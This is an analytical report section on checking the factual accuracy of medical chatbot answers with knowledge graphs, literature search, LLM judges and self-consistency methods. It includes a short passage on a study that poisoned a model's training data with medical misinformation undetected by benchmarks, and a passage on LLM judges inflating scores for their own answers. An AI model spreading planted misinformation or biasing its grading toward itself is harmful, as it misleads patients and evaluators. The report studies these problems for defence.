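FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4, but the sample was small. Each clinician graded only five answers. Each of the 16 questions had three answers, from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official source, so the correlation covers at most 48 answers. If these were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.51 to 0.82 for FAITH and -0.21 to 0.36 for BLEU-4. FAITH therefore did better than BLEU-4 here, but its accuracy remains quite uncertain.

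The clinicians also rated the official answers highest on every criterion, then GPT-4o's, then Llama's. A metric could owe part of its correlation to differences between these three groups, without detecting which of GPT-4o's answers contained a mistake.

A larger test supports the result. Experts assessed 345 summaries of randomised trials, written by three models. FAITH's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the experts' judgments, the highest of the metrics Zhou and colleagues tried. FAITH also gave clearly different scores to true and false claims in two collections totalling 1,050 health claims.

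FAITH's recall for the worst claim in an answer was only 0.59, possibly because it drops any claim with a term it can't match. Suppose FAITH matches seven of an answer's ten claims, and their average score is 0.6. If one of the other three recommends a dangerously high dose, the answer still scores 0.6 and FAITH can't identify the error. The dropped claims are unlikely to be random, since new drugs and unusual wordings are probably the hardest to match. A FAITH score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims it covers.

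FAITH's performance also depends on the knowledge graph it uses. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the graph with two others, performance changed, but the order of the five models they compared stayed the same. Performance fell when they deleted a random 20% of the concepts or added 20% false links.

They also used FAITH as a filter, having GPT-4o skip the exam questions whose draft answers scored lowest. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved, and by more than when they filtered by the model's own uncertainty. The remaining answers also had higher FAITH scores, but only because the filter had removed the low ones, so that increase isn't evidence that the filter works.

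### Screening a poisoned model

A knowledge graph has an advantage over an LLM judge if someone has tampered with the judge's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) corrupted 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful completions increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Screening the output against a biomedical knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, with an F1 of 85.7%. An LLM judge trained on the same corrupted text might have accepted those responses.

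### Conditions that triples leave out

Beta blockers help many people with stable heart failure, but doctors usually avoid starting them while the condition is rapidly getting worse. The triple (beta blockers, treat, heart failure) cannot record this difference. Similarly, a graph can correctly record bowel surgery as a treatment for diverticulitis, because some complicated cases need it. That link would then support the false claim at the start of this report that a patient with a mild case needs an operation.

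Ji and colleagues instruct their claim extractor to put conditions into the relation, as in (drug A, reduces X when, taken with food). This preserves the meaning, but a knowledge graph is unlikely to contain a relation called "reduces X when".

### Searching the literature

Papers and guidelines do contain such conditions. A checker can search this literature for passages relevant to a claim, then judge whether a passage entails the claim, much as VeriFact does with a patient's notes.

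The second step, judging whether an article supports a claim, is difficult even with the right article. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to make this judgment for articles in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. On 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five datasets, the models were right 72.8% and 73.2% of the time. Much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%.

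Some of the remaining errors are probably in the datasets. For example, one claim is that four therapies reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the article covers only two of them. Med-V1 labelled the claim partly supported, while the dataset's answer was neutral. Splitting the claim into four, one for each therapy, would have avoided the problem.

People find the task hard too. Three annotators with biomedical training each read 100 claims, each paired with an article's title and abstract, and decided whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. Their initial labels matched the final ones on only 73, 75 and 78 of the pairs.

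A simpler approach is to rely on one trusted reference work. *Dr. Chatbot* checked chatbots' statements about carpal tunnel syndrome against UpToDate and accepted a statement only if an exact quotation supported it. By this test, 86.0% of the statements from AMBOSS GPT were verifiable, compared with 71.8% of those from GPT-4o. The other statements could still be true. GPT-4o made about nine more statements per answer, and UpToDate may not have covered some of them.

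### Correcting the text check with a graph

Ji and colleagues' MedRAGChecker checks claims against both medical papers and a knowledge graph. They designed it for systems that search the literature and write an answer from the passages they find. Such answers can still contain false statements, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* points out.

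MedRAGChecker splits an answer into triples and gives each claim two scores between 0 and 1. The text score p is the probability that the retrieved passages entail the claim, according to three small language models trained to imitate GPT-4.1. The graph score s measures how plausible the claim is given the links in a knowledge graph. If p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, the program combines them:

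P = σ(β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s))

Here logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1, and β is the weight of the text score. In all other cases, the text score does not change.

MedRAGChecker's main example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. This is false, because aspirin can give these children Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The retrieved passages don't mention the syndrome, and the text score is 0.93. The graph score is 0.05, and the combined score is 0.18, so MedRAGChecker correctly rejects the claim.

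The result depends heavily on β. The logits of 0.93 and 0.05 are about 2.59 and -2.94, so a combined score of 0.18 implies a β of about 0.26. But Ji and colleagues recommend a β of 0.7 and accept claims that score at least 0.5. With that weight the combined score is 0.72, and MedRAGChecker would accept the claim that aspirin is safe. The graph score would have to be below about 0.002 to change the verdict. (They also recommend rescaling the graph scores, which can push the lowest ones close to 0.)

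MedRAGChecker has a further problem when it uses BioPortal, the larger of the two graphs tested. It looks up the properties of the first concept in a claim, such as its indications and contraindications, and gives the claim a score of 0.9 if the second concept appears among them. As described, the rule ignores which property matched, so a recorded contraindication could raise the score of a claim that a drug is safe.

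### The coverage problem

A graph can only help with concepts it contains. Ji and colleagues also tested DRKG, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases built to find new uses for existing drugs. It covered 62.7% of the pairs of concepts in their claims, while BioPortal, which joins many medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. DRKG's coverage fell to 45% for PubMedQA, a set of research questions.

If a graph lacks a link, a checker may wrongly treat the gap as a contradiction. Ji and colleagues report a hallucination rate (the share of claims that the program labels contradicted) of 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal, compared with 29.2% for the text check alone. They attribute the nine-point difference between the graphs mainly to coverage.

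Their detailed results don't support this well. The published averages match the individual results only if one includes a fourth model, which they had excluded because its extracted claims were so poor. They also combined the scores for every linked claim when using DRKG, but applied the rule about strong conflicts, which they call gating, when using BioPortal. The table shows the hallucination rates for the three remaining models and the averages calculated from those rates.

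| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | DRKG, no gating | BioPortal, no gating | BioPortal, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Average | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

Without gating, the two graphs differ by less than one point on average. DRKG nearly doubled the rate for Meditron3, as expected if missing links were mistaken for contradictions, but it halved the rate for Med-Qwen2. The low average in the last column comes mostly from gating, and mostly from one model.

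Even that improvement is puzzling. Gating applies only when the text score is high and the graph score is low, so it can only lower a claim's support. Yet the share of supported claims in Med-Qwen2's answers rose from 62.3% to 69.6%, and fewer claims were labeled contradicted. Something else in the calculation must have changed the labels, perhaps the step that converts scores into verdicts.

The answers are the same in every column, so a lower hallucination rate isn't necessarily more accurate either. The three small models that check the text are also weak at recognising contradictions. They gave the same label as GPT-4.1 in 87.4% of cases, but their F1 for contradictions was only 41.3%.

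To test whether the graph improved the verdicts, Ji and colleagues had two annotators judge 86 claims on which the text check and the combined check disagreed. They report that the annotators agreed with the combined check on 69.8% of the claims and with the text check on 63.4%. These figures add up to more than 100%, but a person can agree with only one of two different verdicts, so the sample must also have included claims on which the two checks agreed.

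Another difficulty is that the annotators were instructed to judge each claim only from the retrieved passages, not from their own knowledge. In the aspirin example, the passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, so an annotator who followed the instructions might well have agreed with the text check. The study therefore measures faithfulness to the passages, but the main reason for adding a graph is to catch false claims that are faithful to them.

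A breakdown of 199 changed verdicts suggests that a graph is most useful for checking claims about drugs. The graph corrected 72% of the changed verdicts on drug side effects and 68% of those on drugs and the diseases they treat, but only 51% of those on genes and diseases. It made 23% of the changed verdicts on general lifestyle advice worse.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee that the graph contains the fact needed to check a claim. It may include both aspirin and Reye's syndrome but no link between them. The program may also match a term to the wrong concept. In a check of 100 claims linked to DRKG, 78% of subjects and 76% of objects were matched correctly.

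### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Some chatbots cite web pages, so a checker can use those pages as evidence without having to search for any. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such citations with a program called SourceCheckup. They asked seven models 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and cited pages.

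An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, and the model under test answers it with a list of links. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements, and the program downloads the linked pages. GPT-4 then compares every statement with every page, so four statements and three pages require 12 comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it, and an answer is fully supported if all its statements are.

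Three doctors checked 284 of GPT-4's verdicts, and the majority agreed with GPT-4 in 88.0% of cases. Splitting the answers into statements also worked well. All 330 statements that a doctor examined came from the original answers, and only six statements had been left out.

In the 2025 study, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred at random, about 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The actual share was about half, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers.

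These models are now old, and the earliest ones often invented links. Without web access, only 40% to 70% of their links worked. Newer systems open real pages, but recent tests don't always check whether those pages support the claims, as Wu and colleagues did. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbeBench*, had 17 systems write guidelines on 50 types of tumour. On their measure of "factual consistency", GPT-5.2 scored 69.3% and Baichuan-M3-Plus 97.1%. A claim passes this test if a cited page opens and covers the same or a closely related topic. The claim that aspirin is safe for children would therefore pass if it cited a page on aspirin and Reye's syndrome. Baichuan-M3-Plus also reproduced only 28.3% of the claims in the expert guidelines.

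People make citation errors too. Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to find statements in clinical guidelines that their cited papers did not support. They checked 100 of the flagged cases by hand and found that a significant proportion were real errors, many of them about the effects of treatments.

A supported statement can still be false if the page supporting it is unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), a study of general chatbots, therefore separately records whether support comes from credible or non-credible pages. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a reader needs to know whether a page suits the decision at hand, which depends on its date, the study's design and the patients it covered.

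### Missing evidence

A lack of evidence for a claim can mean that the claim is false, that nobody has studied the question, or that the search failed. Checkers differ in how they handle missing evidence. FAITH drops a claim if it can't match a concept, SourceCheckup counts the statement as unsupported, and MedRAGChecker has a separate neutral label.

Judges don't always apply such labels consistently. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o the same claims and passages. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from research papers, they chose the same label for 96.2% of the claims. On MedRedQA, which contains questions from Reddit users about their own health, they agreed on only 32.1%. In one model's MedRedQA answers, GPT-4.1 labelled 48.0% of the claims as contradicted, while GPT-4o labelled only 5.6% as contradicted and most of the rest as neutral. Research papers rarely address one person's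 exact situation, and GPT-4.1 seems to have counted this against a claim more often than GPT-4o did.

### Outdated evidence

Old papers stay in PubMed after medical advice changes. In 2022, for example, a US expert panel advised people aged 60 or older not to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. A checker that retrieved only earlier studies and guidelines that favoured aspirin might accept outdated advice.

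Sorting the results by date helps, but a small study from this year may be weaker evidence than a large trial from ten years ago. Graphs have a similar problem if their links carry no dates. Zhou and colleagues used the 2025 release of the UMLS, and a checker that kept using it would penalise a growing number of correct answers about new treatments.

The medical literature also contains fake references. An audit in *The Lancet*, described in Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026), found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers. Those papers were only about 0.1% of the 2.5 million screened, but the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. A checker that compares a claim with a paper's abstract would miss fake references in the paper.

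### Conflicting evidence

Reliable papers can disagree too. While preparing training data for Med-V1, Jin and colleagues had a model use one paper to write the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants more than epsilon-aminocaproic acid does. A search then found another paper that contradicts the claim, in which patients given epsilon-aminocaproic acid lost the least blood. Choosing between the papers would require comparing the studies' size and design.

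Checkers' rules often ignore such conflicts. MedRAGChecker's instructions to GPT-4.1 define a claim as entailed if at least one passage supports it and as contradicted if at least one passage states the opposite. Both definitions apply in the case of the two papers on liver transplants. SourceCheckup accepts a statement if any cited page supports it, even if another contradicts it.

This kind of rule also rewards long lists of citations. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each irrelevant page as support, a false statement citing one such page would pass 5% of the time, and one citing ten would pass about 40% of the time, assuming the mistakes were independent.

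## Language models as judges, with and without a reference

Checking an answer against papers or a knowledge graph takes several steps, and each can fail. A simpler, inexpensive option is to ask a language model whether the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade answers about rare diseases, and each grade cost less than one cent and took about 1.7 seconds.

### What a judge is told

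A judge's instructions usually contain the question, the answer to grade and a scale, and sometimes a reference answer. In MORQA, Yim and colleagues told GPT-4o to give 1 to a complete and medically correct answer, 0.5 to an incomplete but partly correct one, and 0 to an incomplete one that might contain incorrect advice. This scale doesn't cover a complete answer with one dangerous mistake, so the judge has to score it without guidance.

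Zhao and colleagues tried four prompts, ranging from one that simply asked for a score to one that defined accuracy and described every score. The wording made little difference to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without a reference, the correlations between their scores and the doctors' ratings stayed between 0.67 and 0.73. The wording affected the smaller open models more.

A language model judge needs less medical knowledge when it has a reference answer. If the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin", the judge can reject "Do take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin" because the two sentences contradict each other, even if it knows nothing about either drug. Without the reference, it must have learned in training that the combination can cause serious bleeding, but it will produce a score even if it hasn't.

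### Taking the reference away

Yim and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade the same English answers with three, two, one and no references. The table gives the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between the models' grades and the experts' overall ratings.

| Questions | Judge | 3 references | 2 references | 1 reference | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
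| Skin | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Wounds | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Wounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

On skin questions, the whole benefit came from the first reference. Without a reference, GPT-4o did worse than BERTScore, which had a correlation of about 0.35 when it used the references. On wound questions, GPT-4o without a reference did slightly better than BERTScore.

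These questions are unusually hard to judge without a reference answer because they come with photographs. In one, a patient has tried a spray and then a corn ointment on a spot that keeps getting worse, and asks for a diagnosis. The doctor diagnosed a plantar wart. A judge that has this answer only needs to check whether the model's reply gives the same diagnosis, but a judge without it has to make the diagnosis from the photograph. Models may be poor at judging answers about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of such answers. When the more informative answer was the wrong one in half the pairs, the judges' accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

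The experts could also see the references while rating. This may have biased their ratings towards the references and made the judges look better with references than they were. Both judges date from 2024.

Zhao and colleagues' questions about rare lymphatic diseases had no pictures. On these questions, removing the reference lowered the strong judges' Spearman correlations with the specialists' ratings much less than it did on questions with pictures.

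| Judge | With a reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.758 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.596 | 0.409 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.552 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.506 | 0.183 |

(The paper's text gives 0.661 for GPT-4 and 0.662 for GPT-4o without a reference, which would make their losses somewhat larger.)

GPT-4 had also written the references, so it could probably have reproduced them when they were removed, while DeepSeek-R1-14B may not have known the information they contained. In MORQA, the references came from doctors, and both judges did much worse without them. The two studies are consistent if a reference helps mainly by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks.

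Even without references, the strong judges ranked the six models in nearly the same order as the doctors did, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.867.

### Newer judges

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges, some more recent. They had five models each answer 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect.

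Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which makes their comparison fairer than most. The physicians' average kappa was 0.709. The kappa with the majority of all ten physicians was 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.616 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and only 0.327 for the small Gemma 3 4B. The best panel of five judges was no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Fill-in-the-gap answers are short, and the physicians had the flashcard's answer as guidance, so this result is weak evidence about long answers without a reference. Repeating the MORQA test with judges like these would show how much of the drop came from the age of the models.

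The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. A hospital could not rely on these judges to abstain when a case was doubtful and should go to a doctor.

Results are mixed on longer or less structured tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as information extraction, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports. These ranges combine different studies, so they are only a rough guide. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also describes a study in which the best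 of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

A judge may use a reference poorly. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Where judges and experts disagreed, the judges had often relied on surface overlap with the reference, much as BLEU does, and missed errors elsewhere in the answer.

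*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language model judges often failed to follow the reference when researchers replaced it with one that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Ignoring the reference would be useful with a benchmark like ClinicalBench, where more than half of the references had faults, but harmful when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

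### A metric as a model of good answers

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that removing the reference creates a problem that a high correlation can hide. They describe a text-generating model as a function θ that scores every possible output y for an input x. The model tries to find the output with the highest score:

output = the y that maximises θ(x, y)

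A reference-free metric M(x, y) scores an output y for an input x. Every input has a highest-scoring output, so one could use the metric to generate text. A reference-based metric M(x, y, y*) also uses a reference y*, which the model under test does not have.

Grading with a reference-free metric therefore means using one model as the standard for another. A developer can raise the score by searching for outputs that the metric scores highly, whether or not they are good. Because the metric rewards similarity to those outputs, it will penalise a system that writes something better but different.

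Deutsch and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. One of their metrics, Prism-src, scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. They used that same model to generate the translations it rated most probable. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover", and for a sentence about a man with a bad hangover, the model wrote that he "has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this translation at -0.4 and the correct human translation at -1.6, where higher is better.

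They then used the outputs that each metric scored highest as references, and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to them. The average correlation between this similarity and the metric's own scores was 0.95 for Prism-src, and 0.92 and 0.88 for the other two metrics. Scoring a system with one of these metrics was therefore almost the same as comparing its output with a model-written reference.

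A weakness of the experiments is that Deutsch and colleagues estimated the quality of the optimised outputs with reference-based metrics instead of human ratings. They also discuss an earlier analysis that found no sign that this bias made Prism-src's rankings of systems worse.

It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to LLM judges. Prism-src uses the same function to write a translation and to score it. Grading is a different task from answering, so a chatbot told to grade may reject an answer it would have written itself. Mathematically, the judge must score some answer to each question highest, but that answer may not resemble the judge's own writing.

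### Judges that see evidence

The formal argument also applies to some checkers that consult evidence. VeriFact checks a summary against the same record the summarising model was given, so the obvious way to optimise the score is to copy from the record. But copied sentences would at least be faithful to the record, whereas the output that a judge working from memory scores highest may be a shared misconception. A judge's training also contains nothing about which of this patient's lungs has the tumour, so its scores are less likely to favour its own version.

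A knowledge graph or a set of guidelines can work more like a reference, because it may contain information that the answering model lacked. This advantage shrinks if the answering model searches the same material. In all these systems, a language model may still interpret the evidence, and it can rely on what it learned in training where the evidence is incomplete. For example, a judge might accept a claim about aspirin that the retrieved passages neither support nor contradict.

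A small non-medical test suggests that evidence helps language models judge answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot that answers students' questions about their institution's policies. Its agreement with human raters (weighted kappa) was 0.40 on whether the retrieved documents supported an answer, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. It also graded correctness more leniently, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against the raters' 1.24.

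Deutsch and colleagues accept that reference-free evaluation is a natural fit for judging faithfulness to a source. They recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress. Stanford's monitoring of its record summaries fits this recommendation. A public ranking of models by VeriFact score would go against it, because developers would have a reason to optimise for the score.

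### Favouring their own answers

If judges prefer text like their own, they should overrate their own answers. Philipp and colleagues tested this by having judges from other model families assess the same answers. Four of the five judges accepted more of their own answers than the judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B accepted 4 points fewer. Judges also tended to favour other models from their own family.

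Part of this may be leniency, because a judge that accepts more answers from every model would produce the same result. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Gemma 3 rated answers from Gemma 2, an older model in the same family, 0.85 points higher than doctors did, but it also overrated the other five models' answers by an average of 0.57 points.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade one another on HealthBench and measured how much each model inflated its own score, after subtracting its general leniency. The bonus was 4.6 points out of 100 for GPT-5 and 10.9 for Gemma 3 4B. For the other ten models, it was between -2.1 and +2.6. The bias is therefore large in some judges and small or absent in others, and a bonus of four or five points could change the order of the leading models.

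Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for these answers, so they used the majority vote of five large judges as the standard. This standard would miss errors that most of those judges share. The bias affected accuracy criteria less than criteria on communication and emergency referrals. The latter matter for safety because they would cover a missing warning to seek urgent care. In a separate test with criteria that a program could check, a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

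The cause of this preference is still unclear. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work linking it to how familiar a text is to the judge, which would fit Deutsch and colleagues' argument. Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was more closely linked to the judge's ability to recognise its own output, and to length, than to how predictable the text was to the judge.

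### Length and polish

Whether an LLM judge prefers long answers depends on the judge, although reviews often list this preference as a general fault. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions that had extra filler. Three judges preferred the padded version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the correlation between length and score was 0.03 for GPT-4 and at most 0.16 for the other judges, compared with 0.17 for the doctors they were supposed to imitate.

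Polish is harder to measure, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that judges often confuse presentation with substance and sometimes invent flaws in an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked down cautious or clumsy phrasing more heavily than the clinicians did, even when the advice was acceptable. Such a judge could score a doctor's hurried but correct reply too low.

### Criteria written by physicians

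Telling a judge what to look for in each answer can help it. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and the median conversation has 11. Each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain. GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible total.

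The following invented criteria show how it might work for the diverticulitis reply, which defined the disease correctly but told the patient to have an operation.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what diverticulitis is | 3 | Yes |
| Says that most mild cases need no operation | 7 | No |
| Advises urgent care for fever or worsening pain | 8 | No |
| Says that this patient needs an operation | -9 | Yes |

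The score is (3 − 9) / (3 + 7 + 8), or about −0.33. With the criteria, the judge can detect the missing warning without knowing how doctors treat diverticulitis. But like a reference answer, a set of criteria works for only one question, and it misses any error the physician did not foresee.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated HealthBench's test of its grader on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians' verdicts, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other's.

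This average covers many kinds of criteria, some harder to judge than others. When the criterion is that an answer contains no factual errors, the judge has no list of facts to look for and must rely on its own knowledge. In Kaul and Khurshid's 5,105 cases with this criterion, the same calculation gives about 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.63 for the clinicians. For the verdict "contains errors" alone, F1 is 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for the clinicians. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other on this criterion, but in both cases agreement on which answers contain errors is low.

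More specific criteria seem to help judges agree with human raters. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluated answers from personal health assistants, kappa with six experts was 0.787 for a judge using detailed criteria and 0.431 for one using general principles. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 criteria. This agreement is high even if most criteria received the same verdict, but it covers only one model's answers.

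### Training on graded errors

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*. Their method, MedVAL, trains a judge on texts with errors of known severity. The judge sees the input and the output, for example a radiologist's findings and a model's summary of them. In one case, the summary suggested pneumonia although nothing in the findings did, and a physician graded the error as high risk.

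The judge gets no reference summary, because a hospital would not have one for a new scan. It also does not need one, because its task is to check whether the output is consistent with the input findings. A reference could even cause errors, since physicians' texts often contain facts that are missing from the input.

To make the training data, GPT-4o writes a clean output and a corrupted one for each input. The intended damage δ is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and corresponds to no, low, moderate or high risk. GPT-4o then grades both outputs without help from physicians. If it gives the clean output a damage of a and the corrupted one a damage of b, the consistency score is

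M = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

The first term penalises finding damage in the clean output, and the second penalises misjudging the corrupted one. The third checks that the difference between the two grades matches the intended damage. The sum is at most 6, so M lies between 0 and 1. Aali and colleagues keep examples with an M of at least 0.9.

The filter drops examples in which GPT-4o misses a serious error but keeps those in which it misses a small one. Suppose GPT-4o inserts a moderate error (δ = 0.67) and then misses it, so a and b are both 0. M is 1 − 0.90/6, or 0.85, and the filter drops the example. If the missed error is low-risk (δ = 0.33), M is 0.96 and the example stays. Because the new judge learns from GPT-4o's grades, it would then be trained to grade this text as error-free.

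For the test, 12 physicians graded the risk of 840 outputs from six tasks, again generated with prompts that asked for errors of varying severity. Outputs graded as moderate or high risk counted as unsafe. Training raised the average F1 for detecting unsafe outputs from 66.2% to 82.8% across five models. Most of this gain came from one very weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. The average for the other four rose only from 78.9% to 83.3%.

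GPT-4o's F1 fell from 85.8% to 84.9% after training. It detected fewer of the unsafe outputs, 79.2% instead of 83.5%, but also wrongly flagged fewer safe ones. Training seems most useful for making a small judge that a hospital can run on its own computers.

The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 56% of the test outputs were unsafe, so a program that flagged every output as unsafe would have an F1 of about 71%. If only 5% of outputs were unsafe, about three quarters of the untrained GPT-4o's warnings would be false alarms.

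In one of the six tasks, models answered consumers' questions about medicines, and the judge received only the question and the answer, with no real source. GPT-4o still did well at choosing among the four risk levels. Its F1 was 59.8% before training, second only to its result on summaries of consultations, and 69.5% after training, its best result on any task. Common questions about medicines probably appear often in training data, so a judge can draw on that data instead of a reference. The data is less likely to include anything like a particular patient's photograph of a wound.

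## Disagreement between a model's own answers as a warning sign

Researchers can ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree, rather than rely on a judge's medical knowledge. Models pick their words partly at random, so a model with no firm basis for a number may write 4 grams in one answer and 3 in the next. Such disagreement is a sign that the model is inventing the number.

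A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. At 0 it nearly always picks the most probable next word, and at 1 it picks words in proportion to their probabilities.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a test that uses only a model's text. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies at temperature 0, then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. In the best variant of the method, a language model checks whether each of the 20 versions supports a given sentence in the original. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it, so a sentence that 15 versions don't support scores 0.75.

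Across the biographies, these scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of accuracy. The correlation was only 0.58 when BERTScore compared the sentences. It was 0.86 when the language model checked each sentence against the opening of the person's Wikipedia article instead of the other versions, so outside evidence still worked better than agreement between the model's answers. The test was fairly easy, because 73% of GPT-3's sentences contained errors.

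### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers differs in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, which is usually 4 g. The model answers ten times at temperature 1. Some answers give "4 g", some "4,000 mg a day" and some "eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours", but one gives 6 g.

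Two answers go into the same group if a language model finds that each entails the other, given the question. "4 g" and "4,000 mg a day" meet this test. "4 g a day, with at least four hours between doses" entails "4 g a day", but the shorter answer does not entail the longer one, so these two go into different groups. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

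With pᵢ for the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If nine answers are 4 g and one is 6 g, the entropy H is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If the ten answers split into groups of four, three and three, H is about 1.09. If all ten differ, H reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
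|---|---|
| Four say 4 g, three say 3 g, three say 6 g | 1.09 |
| Nine say 4 g, one says 6 g | 0.33 |
| Nine say 6 g, one says 4 g | 0.33 |
| All say 4 g | 0 |
| All say 6 g | 0 |

The entropy formula does not use the true dose, so ten identical answers of 6 g, which can damage the liver, get the same score as ten correct ones. Entropy measures how unstable an answer is, and a low score does not show that the answer is true.

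High entropy does not prove an error either. Suppose all ten answers give 4 g, but three also mention the four-hour interval. If those three are grouped separately from the other seven, the entropy is 0.61, which is higher than when one answer gives a dangerous dose. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

This version of the formula only counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which many companies don't disclose. The two versions perform similarly.

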